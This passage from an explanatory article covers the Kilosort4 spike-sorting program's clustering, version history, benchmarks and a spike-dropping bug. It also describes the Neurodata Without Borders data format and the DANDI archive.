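By this stage the program has detected spikes but has not yet assigned them to neurons. A template may have matched spikes from two similar cells, or several templates may have matched spikes from the same cell. Kilosort4 therefore discards the templates and groups the spikes again, working on about 40 micrometres of the probe at a time.

Kilosort links each spike to the most similar spikes in a sample of 25,000. Starting from 200 provisional groups, it repeatedly moves each spike to the group that contains most of its neighbours, with a penalty to stop large groups from absorbing everything. Standard grouping programs work poorly on neural data because one neuron may have fired 100,000 times and another fewer than 1,000. Settings that preserve the smaller group of spikes can split the larger one into hundreds of pieces.

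Kilosort4's procedure also tends to leave some neurons in several pieces. Pachitariu and colleagues preferred this error because it is much easier to join two pieces of a neuron than to find the right place to divide a group that contains two neurons. To choose which pieces to consider joining first, the program calculates

γ = 2m Kᵢⱼ / (kᵢ kⱼ)

for each pair of groups i and j. Here Kᵢⱼ is the number of links between the two groups (no longer a template), kᵢ and kⱼ count the links attached to each group, and m is the total number of links. The ratio compares the actual links between the groups with the number expected if links were random. Joining the pairs with the highest ratios first produces a tree of possible mergers.

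The program then checks these mergers with two tests that people commonly use when sorting by hand. The first places the spikes from both groups along the line that best separates them. A single hump in their distribution suggests one neuron, while two humps with a dip between them suggest two. This test can fail when drift has changed the shape of a neuron's spikes partway through a recording, so the second test uses the timing of the spikes.

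After a spike, a neuron cannot fire again for a refractory period of 1 to 5 milliseconds. If two groups of spikes come from the same neuron, a spike in one should almost never fall within a couple of milliseconds of a spike in the other. If the groups came from two independent neurons, each firing ten times a second for an hour, about 1,800 pairs of spikes would fall in the five one-millisecond bins around zero delay. Kilosort4 treats the groups as one neuron if it finds fewer than a quarter of that number (450) and the shortage is unlikely to be due to chance.

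Finally, the program compares units across the whole probe and merges those that have similar waveforms and pass the timing test. It labels a unit "good" if it estimates that contamination by other neurons' spikes is below 20%, so a good unit can still include some spikes from other neurons.

Pachitariu and colleagues switched off steps one at a time to see how each affected the sorting of simulated recordings. Removing drift correction, the match-and-subtract step or the timing test strongly affected the results. But correcting drift by a single amount across the whole probe made little difference, even though the simulated drift varied with depth. They suggest that later steps can catch some of what earlier ones miss, so the importance of a step may depend on the rest of the program.

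### What each version changed

Kilosort4 contains parts from several earlier versions. The dates below are the developers' own; the paper on version 4 followed in April 2024.

| Version | Year | Main additions | Main parts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2016 | Filtering and whitening; learned templates; matching and subtracting | – |
| 2 | 2018 | Templates that follow drift; automatic splitting and merging | Filtering and whitening; matching and subtracting |
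| 2.5 | 2020 | Drift correction applied to the voltages | The rest of version 2 |
| 3 | 2021 | A new clustering method, used again after spike extraction | Filtering and whitening; drift correction; matching and subtracting |
| 4 | 2023 | Graph-based clustering; the merging tree; all code in Python | Filtering and whitening; drift correction; matching and subtracting |

In tests, the first version of Kilosort produced two to four times as many groups as there were neurons, and users had to merge the extra groups by hand. Version 2 automated most of this merging. It also let each template change gradually as the probe moved, so drift no longer split one neuron's spikes into many groups.

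This approach worked when the probe passed through every position between its start and end points, but it worked poorly when the probe jumped suddenly. Version 2.5 corrects for drift by shifting the voltages instead of adjusting the templates. The developers changed nothing else important, so any difference between the results of versions 2 and 2.5 should come mainly from how they handle drift.

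Up to version 2.5, each template had to correspond to one neuron, because Kilosort did relatively little regrouping afterwards. In version 3, the templates were used only to find spikes, and a second round of clustering assigned those spikes to neurons. Version 3 was less popular than 2.5, but version 4 kept these two steps separate and replaced the clustering method.

The developers could thus improve one part without rebuilding the rest, which is one of the signs of accumulation. But they warn users on Kilosort's installation page that settings from earlier versions will probably not work well in version 4, and Buccino and colleagues consider versions 2.5 and 4 different enough to count as separate sorters.

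### The public data behind Kilosort4

Pachitariu and colleagues relied heavily on recordings that others had shared. They illustrated spike extraction with a public Neuropixels recording from Nick Steinmetz, which spans visual cortex, hippocampus and thalamus. For much of the rest, they used data from the International Brain Laboratory (IBL), a consortium that has made more than 500 Neuropixels recordings public. Kilosort4 starts its search with generic waveform shapes, which can also come from the IBL data.

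The size of that collection mattered most when they built simulations of drift. To simulate a moving probe realistically, they needed to know how a real neuron's spikes look from many closely spaced positions. They searched 512 IBL recordings for smooth probe drift over at least 40 micrometres and found 11 that had it. A laboratory with a few dozen recordings might have found one or none. From those 11, they extracted the waveforms of 597 units that a version of Kilosort had identified.

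They also tried the program on two datasets from the DANDI archive recorded with other kinds of electrode, one in mouse cortex and one in rat hippocampus. They then published their simulated recordings, which other developers can use in their own tests.

The IBL has benefited in return. IBL's own spike-sorting software, also public, takes its clustering method from Kilosort 2.5.

### How it became a common tool

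Pachitariu joined University College London as a postdoctoral researcher with a background in machine learning. His colleagues in the laboratory were testing early Neuropixels probes and collecting more data than existing programs could handle. He wrote the first Kilosort within a year, according to Janelia (2024).

Janelia describes that version as 50 times faster than previous approaches. This is close to the 2016 result for 32-site recordings, which took 10 minutes with Kilosort and about 480 with KlustaKwik, an established sorter. With 128 sites, Kilosort took 29 minutes and KlustaKwik took one to two weeks. The comparison somewhat favors Kilosort, because it ran on a graphics card while KlustaKwik ran on a cluster of ordinary processors. Even so, a program that took a week was of little use to a laboratory that recorded every day.

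Kilosort's code is free, and anyone may modify and redistribute it under an open-source licence. Users need a graphics card with at least 8 gigabytes of memory, which is much cheaper than a computing cluster.

Kilosort also saves its results in a format that opens directly in Phy, a popular program that laboratories already used to inspect and correct units by hand. Other groups have added tools around the two programs. In *Metal microdrive and head cap system for silicon probe recovery*, Vöröslakos, Petersen and colleagues (2021) ran Kilosort through their own program, corrected the units in Phy with their own plug-ins, and passed the results to another package, CellExplorer.

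Researchers still need to do this manual work. For the 2026 study *Low-dimensional population dynamics in the brainstem gate REM sleep*, researchers sorted their recordings with Kilosort 2 or 4, then merged or rejected units by hand in Phy. Pachitariu and colleagues expect Kilosort 4 to need much less correction, but still advise users to check its output.

Data standards play a smaller part in this process. Kilosort's basic input is a plain binary file, and users who have an NWB file can convert it with SpikeInterface, a separate package that reads many formats and runs many sorters. The Kilosort developers don't help develop SpikeInterface or offer support for it. A laboratory may therefore depend on three or four programs that different groups maintain, with nobody responsible for making them all work together.

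Few people maintain Kilosort. The 2024 paper has four authors, and Pachitariu, who leads a laboratory at Janelia, spends most of his time on experiments and analysis. He told the institute that every now and then he could "put a few months into spearheading a new version", and that this would be harder at institutions where he had to teach and write grant applications. *Kilosort 2.5* (Pachitariu, Rossant and colleagues, 2021), the public record of that release, lists 23 contributors, including some from Princeton, Stanford and Oxford. But the program's long-term development seems to have depended on Pachitariu's interest and on an employer that gave him the time.

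Nobody appears to have counted Kilosort's users. Scopus, a database of academic literature, lists 309 citations of the 2016 paper, but that is a poor measure of use. Version 2 came out without a paper, and the developers now ask users of every version to cite the 2024 paper.

The best usage figures come from one organisation, the Allen Institute for Neural Dynamics. Between February 2024 and August 2025, its automated pipeline processed 1,287 recording sessions with 3,126 probe recordings. It used Kilosort 2.5 for 789 of the sessions and Kilosort4 for 468. Buccino and colleagues report that version 4 became the default in November 2024, after it performed better in their tests. Some projects stayed with 2.5 to keep their older and newer recordings comparable.

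Version 4 also took almost twice as long as version 2.5 in their tests. On the institute's rented cloud computers, sorting an hour of data from one probe takes about 2.7 hours and costs $3.24. In 2016, Pachitariu and colleagues described the original program as sorting 384 channels in approximately real time. The institute handles the longer runs by sorting many probes in parallel.

Kilosort's developers no longer provide in-depth support for versions 1 to 3, and they recommend version 4 to anyone who has trouble with those versions. But the Allen Institute has not re-sorted its Visual Coding survey since the 2019 release, according to a reply in *Kilosort2 Bug Fix*, a thread on its user forum. Anyone who downloads the survey's spike times today therefore still gets the output of Kilosort2.

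## How can anyone tell whether a spike sorter is right?

A unit in a downloaded file is a list of spike times, and the list alone doesn't show whether all the spikes came from one neuron. So researchers test sorters on recordings where they know which neuron produced at least some of the spikes, and hope the results also hold for the recordings they care about.

### Scoring a sorter

Suppose a neuron fires 1,000 spikes and the sorter reports a unit with 950. Of these, 900 match true spikes, so the sorter has missed 100 spikes and added 50 false positives. The usual overall score is

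accuracy = matches / (matches + misses + false positives) = 900 / (900 + 100 + 50) ≈ 0.86.

Recall is the share of true spikes the sorter found, here 900 / 1,000 = 0.90. Precision is the share of reported spikes that are real, here 900 / 950 ≈ 0.95. In their tests of Kilosort, Buccino and colleagues count a reported spike as a match if it falls within 0.2 milliseconds of a true one.

Different mistakes can produce the same accuracy. If a sorter splits the neuron into two units of 500 spikes each, each unit has perfect precision but a recall of 0.5, so its accuracy is 0.5. If it merges the neuron with an equally active neighbour, recall is perfect but precision is 0.5, so accuracy is again 0.5. Splitting mainly makes the neuron look less active, which may matter little to a researcher who wants to know which images it responds to. Merging is worse for that researcher because the unit responds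 to whatever excites either cell.

### Three sources of ground truth

The most direct evidence comes from paired recordings, in which a second electrode, in or against a single cell, records that cell's spikes while the probe records from the tissue around it. These experiments are difficult. According to Buccino and colleagues, the existing datasets cover no more than a few dozen neurons. Each recording also tests the sorter on only one cell, so if the sorter reports 300 other units, the second electrode gives no information about them. The cells that experimenters manage to record from this way may not be typical.

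In a simulation, researchers know every spike of every neuron, so they can also count the units a sorter reports that match no real neuron. But they have to choose the spike shapes, the background noise and how the brain moves, and a sorter may do well only because these choices suit it. The waveforms in the Kilosort4 simulations came from units that an earlier version of Kilosort had found, so neurons that Kilosort tends to miss were probably scarce in the test.

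As a compromise, researchers make hybrid recordings by adding spikes to a real recording at chosen times, which preserves the real noise and activity of other neurons. They can add only a few artificial neurons before they change the recording too much, and they can score the sorter only on those neurons. The added spikes must also move with the brain, so the researchers first have to estimate the drift. A sorter that estimates drift in the same way will have an unfair advantage.

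For *SpikeForest*, Magland and colleagues (2020) collected 650 recordings, some paired and some simulated, with around 35,000 units whose spikes were known. They ran ten sorters on the recordings and published the scores on a website, where a laboratory could see which sorter had done best on recordings similar to its own. But Buccino and colleagues report that SpikeForest has not been extended to newer sorters and that its results are now outdated.

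### Checking a recording without ground truth

Most laboratories have no correct answers to check a sorter's output against for their own recordings. The International Brain Laboratory (IBL) described this problem in its *Data Release*, which introduced a set of recordings for testing sorters. The IBL had found that an algorithm that works well for one brain region or electrode type may do poorly on another, and it had very limited ways to judge performance beyond looking at the data.

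One partial check uses the refractory period, as Kilosort4 does when it decides which units to merge. If a unit contains two spikes that are closer together than this, at least one of them must be wrong. The number of such violations gives an estimate of how many spikes came from another neuron. For a unit with N₁ spikes from one neuron and N₂ from another that fires independently, the expected number is about

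violations ≈ 2τN₁N₂ / T,

where τ is the refractory period and T is the length of the recording. Take a unit with 36,000 spikes in an hour, of which 10% belong to a second neuron, and a refractory period of 2 milliseconds. The formula gives 2 × 0.002 × 32,400 × 3,600 / 3,600 ≈ 130 violations. Only about 0.4% of the spikes are visibly wrong, although 10% are in the wrong unit. A small count of violations can therefore be a sign of serious contamination.

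The check cannot detect missed spikes, and it will underestimate contamination if the two neurons are rarely active at the same time. The formula also gives the same result if the two neurons are swapped, so it can't show which one produced most of the unit's spikes.

Another option is to run several sorters and see whether they agree. SpikeInterface, the package that many laboratories use to convert files for Kilosort, was designed to make this practical. It reads more than 30 file formats and gives users a common way to run at least ten sorters. Each sorter comes in a container that fixes its version and everything it depends on, so another laboratory can run exactly the same software.

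In the 2020 paper that introduced SpikeInterface, Buccino and colleagues ran six sorters on one session from the Allen Neuropixels survey. More than 1,000 units appeared in only one sorter's output, and 73 appeared in the output of five or more. Simulations suggested that most of the low-agreement units were false positives.

Agreement between several sorters is strong evidence that a unit is real only if the programs make their mistakes independently. If two sorters each miss 10% of spikes for unrelated reasons, both will miss the same spike only 1% of the time. But if they miss spikes for the same reason, such as a filter that removes small ones, both will miss the same 10% and their outputs will agree perfectly. Many sorters share methods such as template matching and similar ways of filtering the voltages, and the IBL's software takes its clustering method directly from Kilosort 2.5.

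Disagreement is also hard to interpret. A sorter may be the only one to find a real neuron with small spikes. Two sorters may also find the same neuron but fail to match because one has split its spikes into two units. The evidence that most units found by only one sorter are false comes from the simulations, so it is reliable only to the extent that they resemble a real brain. Agreement is useful for choosing which units to trust first, but it can't replace ground truth.

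### Who tested Kilosort4

Kilosort's developers ran the first large benchmark of version 4 themselves. They compared it with ten other sorters, including earlier versions of Kilosort, and it performed best. They have since published the test recordings and a notebook that shows how to reproduce the results.

The notebook uses a simulation with 600 neurons and a medium amount of drift. Each neuron's score is 1 minus its shares of false positives and misses, and a score of at least 0.8 counts as correct. The neuron in the example above, with 10% missed and about 5% false positives, would score about 0.85 and pass. In the original paper, Kilosort4 got 555 of the 600 neurons right. When the developers ran the notebook with a later release, it got 553. The result is evidently stable, but the sorter's developers also built the test and chose the pass mark.

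Buccino and colleagues at the Allen Institute for Neural Dynamics ran a more independent test, posted as a preprint in November 2025 and since published in eLife. They wanted to know whether to replace Kilosort 2.5 with version 4 in their own pipeline, so they used hybrid recordings made from the kind of data they were collecting.

Buccino and colleagues started with 36 recordings from Neuropixels 1.0 probes and 60 from single shanks of Neuropixels 2.0 probes. They added ten artificial neurons to each recording, and did this five times with different neurons, for a total of 4,800. The neurons' waveforms came from public collections, including the IBL's. The neurons fired at random times, on average 15 times a second, with spikes between 50 and 200 microvolts in size. The team estimated drift with a separate program, DREDge, so that the way the added spikes moved would not obviously favor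 either version of Kilosort.

Kilosort4 was more accurate than Kilosort2.5 on both types of probe. The difference was modest on average, about 0.28 standard deviations for the older probes and 0.41 for the newer ones, and was largest for neurons with small spikes. Kilosort4 found 3,652 of the 4,800 artificial neurons with an accuracy of at least 0.2, compared with 3,046 for Kilosort2.5. For neurons that both found, Kilosort4 tended to recover more of the spikes but also to add slightly more false ones.

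This independent test supports the developers' ranking, but the absolute numbers are very different. Kilosort4 found 92% of the neurons in the developers' simulation under a strict criterion, and only 76% of those in the Allen recordings under a very lenient one. The Allen test may have contained more neurons that were too faint to find. A laboratory that reads "92% correct" in a paper therefore shouldn't expect the same from its own probes.

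The Allen test also has weaknesses, some of which Buccino and colleagues list. The added spikes occurred at purely random times, unlike those of real neurons, and the team did not match the added waveforms to the brain region of each recording. The team also compared only two versions of the same program, so the test does not show whether a different sorter would have done better.

SpikeInterface's developers have since made such a claim for Lupin, a sorter they assembled from the methods that did best at each step. In their simulations of 500 neurons, Lupin outperformed Kilosort4 both with and without drift. Once again, the people who built the winning sorter also designed the test. All the sorters they tried did much worse with drift, even after correction, which suggests that moving tissue is a bigger problem than the choice of sorter.

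Such comparisons are rare partly because they take so long. Buccino and colleagues finished the Neuropixels 1.0 part of their comparison in about 14 hours by spreading the work over many rented computers. They estimate that it would have taken 36 days on a single workstation. The pipeline and the hybrid recordings are public, so another group could add a sorter without building a new test.

### How much of the recording can a laboratory throw away?

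The same benchmark can show whether a laboratory can safely discard part of its raw data. Buccino and colleagues compressed recordings with WavPack, a program designed for audio. Its lossless mode, which preserves every measurement exactly, shrinks Neuropixels files about 3.5-fold. A lossy mode discards some detail and can shrink them about sevenfold. A collection like the Allen survey's 70 terabytes of raw voltages would then take up roughly 10 terabytes, compared with 20 under lossless compression.

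Compression had no significant effect on Kilosort4's performance on Neuropixels 1.0 recordings. On Neuropixels 2.0 recordings, it reduced accuracy slightly, mainly for neurons with small spikes. Even at the highest compression, Kilosort4 did better than Kilosort 2.5 did on the intact data.

Across both probe types, the number of artificial neurons that Kilosort4 found fell from 3,612 without loss to 3,405 at the highest compression. Buccino and colleagues describe the overall effect as minimal, though a drop of almost 6% seems to call for a little more caution. The drop may be acceptable to a laboratory that can't afford the storage. But it is permanent if the laboratory deletes the original data, and the faint neurons that are most affected are also the ones that a better sorter might one day recover.

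eLife published the three reviewers' comments in February 2026. The reviewers had only mild reservations, and the journal's assessment called the evidence "compelling". One reviewer considered the pipeline complex and wanted more discussion of how to adapt it, since the best workflow differs between experiments. Another thought the section on limitations could be longer. The third asked whether lossy compression harms the low-frequency signal, which Neuropixels 2.0 probes store together with the spikes. The benchmark scored only spikes, so it provides little evidence that compressed files are suitable for studying hippocampal ripples.

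The third reviewer also questioned one of the pipeline's default quality checks, which rejects a unit if the sorter fails to detect it for more than 20% of the recording. A neuron that fires only during sleep, or during one part of a task, could fail this check even if the sorter sorted its spikes perfectly. This problem matters to anyone who uses the defaults in their own experiment, but it doesn't affect the comparison of the two Kilosort versions, because Buccino and colleagues scored all units before applying any quality checks.

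### Neurons in several pieces

Kilosort4 tends to split some neurons' spikes into several clusters, which someone still has to merge. In *SLAy-ing oversplitting errors in high-density electrophysiology spike sorting*, Koukuntla, DeWeese and colleagues attribute much of the splitting to template matching, which works poorly when the shape of a neuron's spikes changes. Their program, SLAy, looks for clusters to merge after the sorter has finished.

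SLAy uses two kinds of evidence to judge whether two units are pieces of one neuron. A neural network compares the units' waveforms, taking into account where on the probe they appear. The program also measures how far the delays between one unit's spikes and the other's differ from those expected if the units were unrelated. Two pieces of one neuron should show a gap around zero delay, as in Kilosort4's timing test.

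Koukuntla and colleagues first tested SLAy on artificially split units, so they knew which pieces belonged together. SLAy found most of the splits, did substantially better than an existing program, and did not join unrelated units. They then ran it on the original recordings, where they could compare its results only with human judgement. SLAy found about 95% of the merges that human curators had made, and curators accepted about 90% of the merges it proposed.

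These last two figures measure agreement with human curators. Manual curation is an uncertain standard because, as Koukuntla and colleagues point out, it is hard to reproduce. If curators and SLAy both look for similar waveforms and a gap in the spike timing, they may also make the same mistakes. The artificial splits are better evidence, although a sorter may split a real neuron's spikes in ways that the simulation did not include.

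### An error in hundreds of recordings

Kilosort's documentation warns of two bugs in versions 2, 2.5 and 3 that made the program miss spikes at regular intervals. IBL researchers had described the problem in *Spike holes*, a report on Kilosort's public bug tracker. They noticed that for about 7 milliseconds in every 2.19 seconds, the program detected fewer spikes than it should, and often none on the whole probe.

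The gaps fell exactly where one of Kilosort's batches met the next. The IBL team measured the time between silent periods of at least 7 milliseconds. In a healthy recording these times should have no particular pattern, but here they clustered at multiples of the batch length. The pattern was visible in a single recording and much clearer when the team plotted more than 600 together.

Pachitariu, Kilosort's main developer, used a simpler test. He divided each spike time by the batch length and kept the remainder, which gives the spike's position within its batch. If the sorter treats all parts of a batch equally, the spikes should be spread evenly over these positions. In the affected versions, the spike count dipped at the batch edge.

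He traced the problem to two mistakes. In versions 2.5 and 3, one part of the code added a margin to the batch size that the rest of the program did not account for. The other mistake was in code that runs on the graphics card, and it also affected versions 1 and 2. The documentation's warning doesn't mention version 1, but the IBL team saw similar gaps in 91 recordings from Steinmetz that version 1 had probably sorted.

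Outsiders helped find both the original fault and the faults in its repair. The first repair filled the gaps but made the program report every spike at the wrong time, off by the length of the margin, which is 64 samples or about 2 milliseconds. Users soon noticed that the waveforms of their units looked like noise. Pachitariu corrected the timing in a second release, which also needed a new batch size. Another user later noticed that the settings file for version 2 still contained the old batch size.

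If the program missed every spike in each 7-millisecond gap, it lost about 0.3% of all spikes (7 / 2,187). Version 2, which the Allen staff used for their survey, was less affected. Pachitariu estimated that it lost roughly 30% of spikes in a window of about 4 milliseconds, or about 0.05% of spikes overall. The IBL team thought it unlikely that the bug had drastically changed any published result.

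That seems right for most analyses. A loss of 0.3% hardly alters a firing rate, and the gaps fall at different points in different trials. All neurons on a probe go quiet together, which could make them look coordinated, but a rough calculation suggests that complete 7-millisecond gaps would add only about 0.0002 to the correlation between two unrelated neurons that each fire ten times a second. The bug poses a greater risk to a search for rare moments when the whole population falls silent, because it creates such moments.

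The small size of the error also explains why benchmarks were unlikely to catch it. The error would lower a sorter's accuracy from 0.900 to about 0.897, a difference too small to notice amid the usual variation between recordings. Comparing the IBL's data with the Allen survey would not have raised suspicion either, because Kilosort had processed both. The IBL found the error because it had run the same program on hundreds of recordings and looked at when the missing spikes occurred.

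The software was fixed, but not all the affected recordings were sorted again. In *Kilosort2 Bug Fix*, a member of the Allen staff wrote that the institute was unlikely to re-sort the Visual Coding survey because it did not expect a loss of at most 0.3% to affect scientific conclusions. Nobody in the bug tracker discussion announced plans to re-sort other published recordings.

The computing needed to re-sort all 58 sessions, each about two and a quarter hours long with six probes, would cost only around $4,300 at the roughly $5.55 per probe-hour that Buccino and colleagues report for their whole pipeline. The raw voltages are public, so an outsider could do it. But a new sort would produce a new list of units. Someone would have to repeat the quality checks, and the units in existing papers based on the Neuropixels survey would no longer correspond one to one with those in the new files.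 The error is small, so it is probably better to leave the survey alone, provided that people who download it know about the gaps.

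## How does Neurodata Without Borders describe an experiment, and what does it cost?

Neurodata Without Borders (NWB) stores a recording and the information needed to interpret it in the same file. This information differs between laboratories, and often between experiments in the same laboratory, so no fixed set of fields could cover it all. In *The Neurodata Without Borders ecosystem for neurophysiological data science*, Rübel and colleagues describe NWB as a "language" of basic parts that researchers can combine in new ways.

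### Four separate layers

The NWB software has four layers:

- a specification language for defining types of data;
- a schema, which uses that language to define the types neurophysiologists need;
- programming interfaces, the packages that researchers use to read and write files;
- a storage layer, which turns the data into a file on disk.

The specification language has four building blocks. A group works like a folder, a dataset holds an array of values, an attribute is a small piece of information about a group or dataset, and a link points from one part of a file to another. None of them depends on a particular file format. The schema defines everything else using these four, including the types for voltage recordings, films and behaviour.

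Every NWB type consists of the same four building blocks, so to store NWB data in a new file format, the developers only need to decide how the format will represent those four. If the standard had 50 types and each had its own code for writing to disk, they would have to write 50 new pieces of code. The schema stays the same when the format changes, and a student's script that reads one unit's spike times still works. When the developers add a type of data to the schema, the storage layer can already handle the groups and datasets that make it up.

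The developers maintain two programming interfaces, PyNWB for Python and MatNWB for Matlab, and each can read files that the other wrote. MatNWB generates its code automatically from the schema, which makes it easy to update but less flexible about how it stores data. PyNWB first translates each type into the basic building blocks, and separate code then writes those to disk. The developers use PyNWB to experiment with storage formats other than HDF5, the general scientific format that most NWB files use.

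The layers protect users from many changes, but not all. If the developers rename or move something in the schema, programs that use the old name or location can fail, as some AllenSDK users found.

### How one type builds on another

The schema's most general type for recordings is TimeSeries, which can hold any measurement sampled over time. It includes the data, the unit of measurement and the time of each sample. A laboratory can list every time separately or, if the samples are evenly spaced, give only a starting time and a sampling rate. The time of sample n is then

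tₙ = t₀ + n / f,

where t₀ is the time of the first sample, f is the number of samples per second, and n counts from zero. For an hour of voltages at 30,000 samples a second, a full list would contain 108 million times and fill 864 megabytes at eight bytes each. The formula needs only two numbers.

ElectricalSeries is a more specific type of TimeSeries, for voltages recorded from inside the skull. It inherits everything in TimeSeries, so a program that can plot any TimeSeries can plot these voltages too. It also requires a reference to a table that describes each electrode's location and properties, so a spike-sorting program can find the electrode information it needs in the same place in every file.

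### One mouse, one file

Suppose a laboratory shows gratings to a mouse for an hour while a Neuropixels probe records from its visual cortex and hippocampus. The resulting file might contain these parts.

| Part of the file | Contents | Times |
|---|---|---|
| Voltages (an ElectricalSeries) | One column for each of 384 recording sites | From 0.5 seconds, 30,000 samples a second |
| Electrode table | One row for each site, with its position and brain area | None |
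| Sorted units | A list of spikes for each unit | The time of every spike |
| Stimuli | The orientation of each grating | When each grating appeared and disappeared |
| Running speed (a TimeSeries) | The speed of the disk under the mouse | From 2 seconds, 60 samples a second |

The instruments started at different moments and ran at different rates, but all the times refer to one clock. If a vertical grating appeared at 100 seconds, the voltages for that moment are at sample (100 − 0.5) × 30,000 = 2,985,000, and the running speed is at sample (100 − 2) × 60 = 5,880. If a unit's next spikes came at 100.052 and 100.061 seconds, it may have responded to the grating after 52 milliseconds. A user can repeat this for every grating, then separate the trials in which the mouse ran from those in which it stood still.

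The laboratory has to align the clocks before it writes the file. Two devices rarely keep exactly the same time. If one clock runs 20 parts per million faster than the other, they will be 72 milliseconds apart after an hour, which is longer than the neuron's apparent delay. The Allen staff use a light sensor on the screen to prevent such errors. If another laboratory skipped the alignment, its file could still meet every requirement of the format.

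Rübel and colleagues demonstrate the common clock with an Allen Institute recording in which a microscope and an electrode followed the same cell. Their viewer shows the film, the cell's outline, its brightness, the voltage and the spikes together. As the user moves through the film, a line on the traces marks the current frame. Without a common clock, a developer would have to align the streams first, which would take much more code and make mistakes more likely.

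### If the electrode table were missing

Without the electrode table, a stranger who opened the file for the mouse above would have 384 columns of voltages and no record of where each was recorded. She could work out roughly which columns belonged next to each other, because one neuron's spikes often appear on several neighbouring sites. If she knew the model of the probe, she could also look up the spacing of its sites, but she would not know which 384 of the 960 sites the experimenter had chosen.

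She probably could not tell which end of the sequence was deeper in the brain, and could at best guess where the visual cortex ended and the hippocampus began. She could still see from the spike times that a unit responded to vertical gratings, but she could not check a claim that neurons in the hippocampus did so, because she would not know which units were there.

Sorting the spikes again would also be hard, because Kilosort uses the sites' positions at several steps. With the wrong positions, it would combine signals from sites that were far apart.

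NWB reduces this risk by requiring the reference to the table. Software can check that the reference is present but cannot detect a wrong brain area or two swapped rows.

### Adding a new type of data

Neurophysiologists keep inventing experiments that the schema does not cover. For these experiments, a laboratory can write an extension, which defines a new data type in the same specification language as the core schema and usually builds on an existing type. PyNWB and MatNWB can read and write the new type with little adjustment.

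One extension stores the output of large computer simulations of neural circuits. Such a simulation can divide each cell into many compartments and calculate the voltage in every one. The results are values over time, so the extension's CompartmentSeries type builds on TimeSeries. It links to a table that gives the position and label of each compartment, much as ElectricalSeries links to a table of electrodes.

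The laboratory can list its extension in a public catalogue, where others can find it, comment on it and contribute code. The catalogue includes extensions for the three-dimensional shape of a person's cortical surface and for a specialised kind of fluorescence microscopy. Some extensions have broad uses, and others describe a single laboratory's equipment.

If an extension becomes popular, its owners can propose it for the core standard. NWB's technical team reviews the proposal, a working group of likely users tests it, and the wider community can then comment. If the proposal passes, the extension becomes part of a later release. By then, people have tried it in several settings, so they are more likely to have found its faults before it reaches every NWB user.

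The drawback is that two laboratories can write different extensions for the same kind of data. Files using either extension would follow the standard, but an analysis that relied on one would not work on files using the other until somebody adapted it.

### How DANDI uses the format

DANDI, the public archive where the Allen Institute and many other groups deposit recordings, relies on NWB for search as well as storage. Where possible, its software takes facts such as the species and the recording method directly from each NWB file. Visitors can then search the whole archive for, say, probe recordings from rats. If every laboratory stored the species in a different place, DANDI's staff would need separate software to read each laboratory's files, or would have to ask depositors to enter these facts again by hand.

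Rübel and colleagues argue that most repositories are too general to offer such searches and limit the size of deposits. They add that researchers usually deposit data only after publishing. On DANDI, a group can upload data while an experiment is under way, share it with collaborators at other sites and add more later. Each version the group releases is permanently fixed and receives a DOI. Users can also analyse files on the archive's computers through a web browser, which helps when a session is too large to download easily.

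The archive has grown quickly. In the first round of reviews of the NWB paper, a referee counted 71 datasets and 18 terabytes. In their reply, Rübel and colleagues gave 138 NWB datasets and 157 terabytes. The announcement of a workshop, *NeuroDataReHack 2026*, gives over 450 datasets. Neurodata Without Borders' *Supporting NWB* lists more than 398 terabytes in over 120,000 files, and 231 publications that reuse data. Most of these figures measure deposits, which can rise even if few people open the files.

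DANDI also borrows from the Brain Imaging Data Structure (BIDS), a standard for brain scans that mainly prescribes how to name and arrange files in folders. The scans stay in an existing image format, and small text files beside them describe how they were made. A person can browse a BIDS folder without special software and learn a good deal from the file names. An NWB file keeps the measurements and their description together, which suits experiments that combine voltages, films and behaviour on one clock. It also means that nobody can copy the voltages and forget the electrode table. DANDI combines the two approaches by grouping its NWB files by animal or other sample and putting some key facts in their names.

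### Too strict and too loose

NWB can ask too much of the laboratory that writes a file and still leave too much open for the person who reads it.

Most instruments save data in their own formats, so someone has to write a program that converts the recordings and finds the missing information. Many laboratories have no programmer to do this. A project summary from NINDS, the US institute for neurological disorders, calls the usual process "inefficient and error-prone". The project is developing AqNWB, software that lets recording equipment save directly in NWB. A few systems already do this, including one for recording from inside single cells. NWB's developers also run training events and have held at least 139 consultations with 71 institutions and companies. This help makes conversion easier, but the demand for it suggests that many groups would struggle without it.

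The looseness is clearest in descriptions of behaviour. Suppose two laboratories train mice to lick when they see a vertical grating. One might record each response only as right or wrong, while the other distinguishes licking correctly from correctly not licking. Both might omit how long the mouse had to respond. The same program could open both files, but a reader could not safely compare the animals' performance.

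In 2022, Rübel and colleagues wrote that work on describing behavioural tasks was still under way. Other working groups were trying to agree on how to describe an animal's genes and locations in the brain. Without such agreement, one laboratory may write "V1" and another "VISp" for the same visual area, and a simple search for one name will miss data labelled with the other.

Stricter rules would help people who read the files but make conversion even harder. Extensions partly solve this problem, because volunteers can test a detailed description of a task before the core standard requires it of everyone. Until then, files from different laboratories remain hard to compare.

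### A rejection and an appeal

eLife at first rejected the NWB team's paper. The three reviewers agreed that the project had merit, but they thought the manuscript read like an advertisement, did not compare NWB fairly with earlier standards and gave no proof of its advantages.

One reviewer wrote that the paper overstated how widely laboratories had adopted NWB. The reviewer thought that many of the laboratories listed as adopters had contributed test data or taken part in other ways, but did not use NWB for their own work. Changing formats takes a laboratory a lot of work, and most of the benefits go to other people. The reviewer suggested that NWB's developers put more effort into analysis tools, since neuroscientists had often adopted a data format because it came with a program they wanted.

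Kilosort's history fits this argument, since researchers took it up for its speed and prepared their data in the plain binary form it needed.

The NWB team appealed, revised the paper and eventually had it accepted. They removed the mention of the project's awards and a passage on why earlier standards had not succeeded. They moved the example with the microscope and electrode to the front and added a second worked example and a section comparing NWB and DANDI with other systems. They also discussed the limits of NWB and moved the list of adopters to a supplement.

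Rübel and colleagues answered the point about tools by listing popular programs that support NWB, such as SpikeInterface and Suite2p. This answers it only partly, because SpikeInterface also reads many other formats and a laboratory can therefore use it without converting its data to NWB.

The team's answer on adoption also does not resolve the reviewer's main objection. The revised list has more than 50 laboratories, each of which had either put NWB data on DANDI or worked with the team to convert its data. A laboratory could do both and still use its old format every day. Another reviewer had asked for an example of a biological discovery that NWB had made possible. The team did not add one, replying that NWB's purpose was to store diverse data in a unified way and make it easier to find and reuse.

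Ashley Juavinett, a neurobiologist who wrote an online textbook on using NWB data, later made a similar point in The Transmitter's *Neurophysiology data-sharing system faces funding cliff*. She said early work had concentrated on getting datasets into the format, and she thought people were not yet using those datasets as much as the project had hoped.

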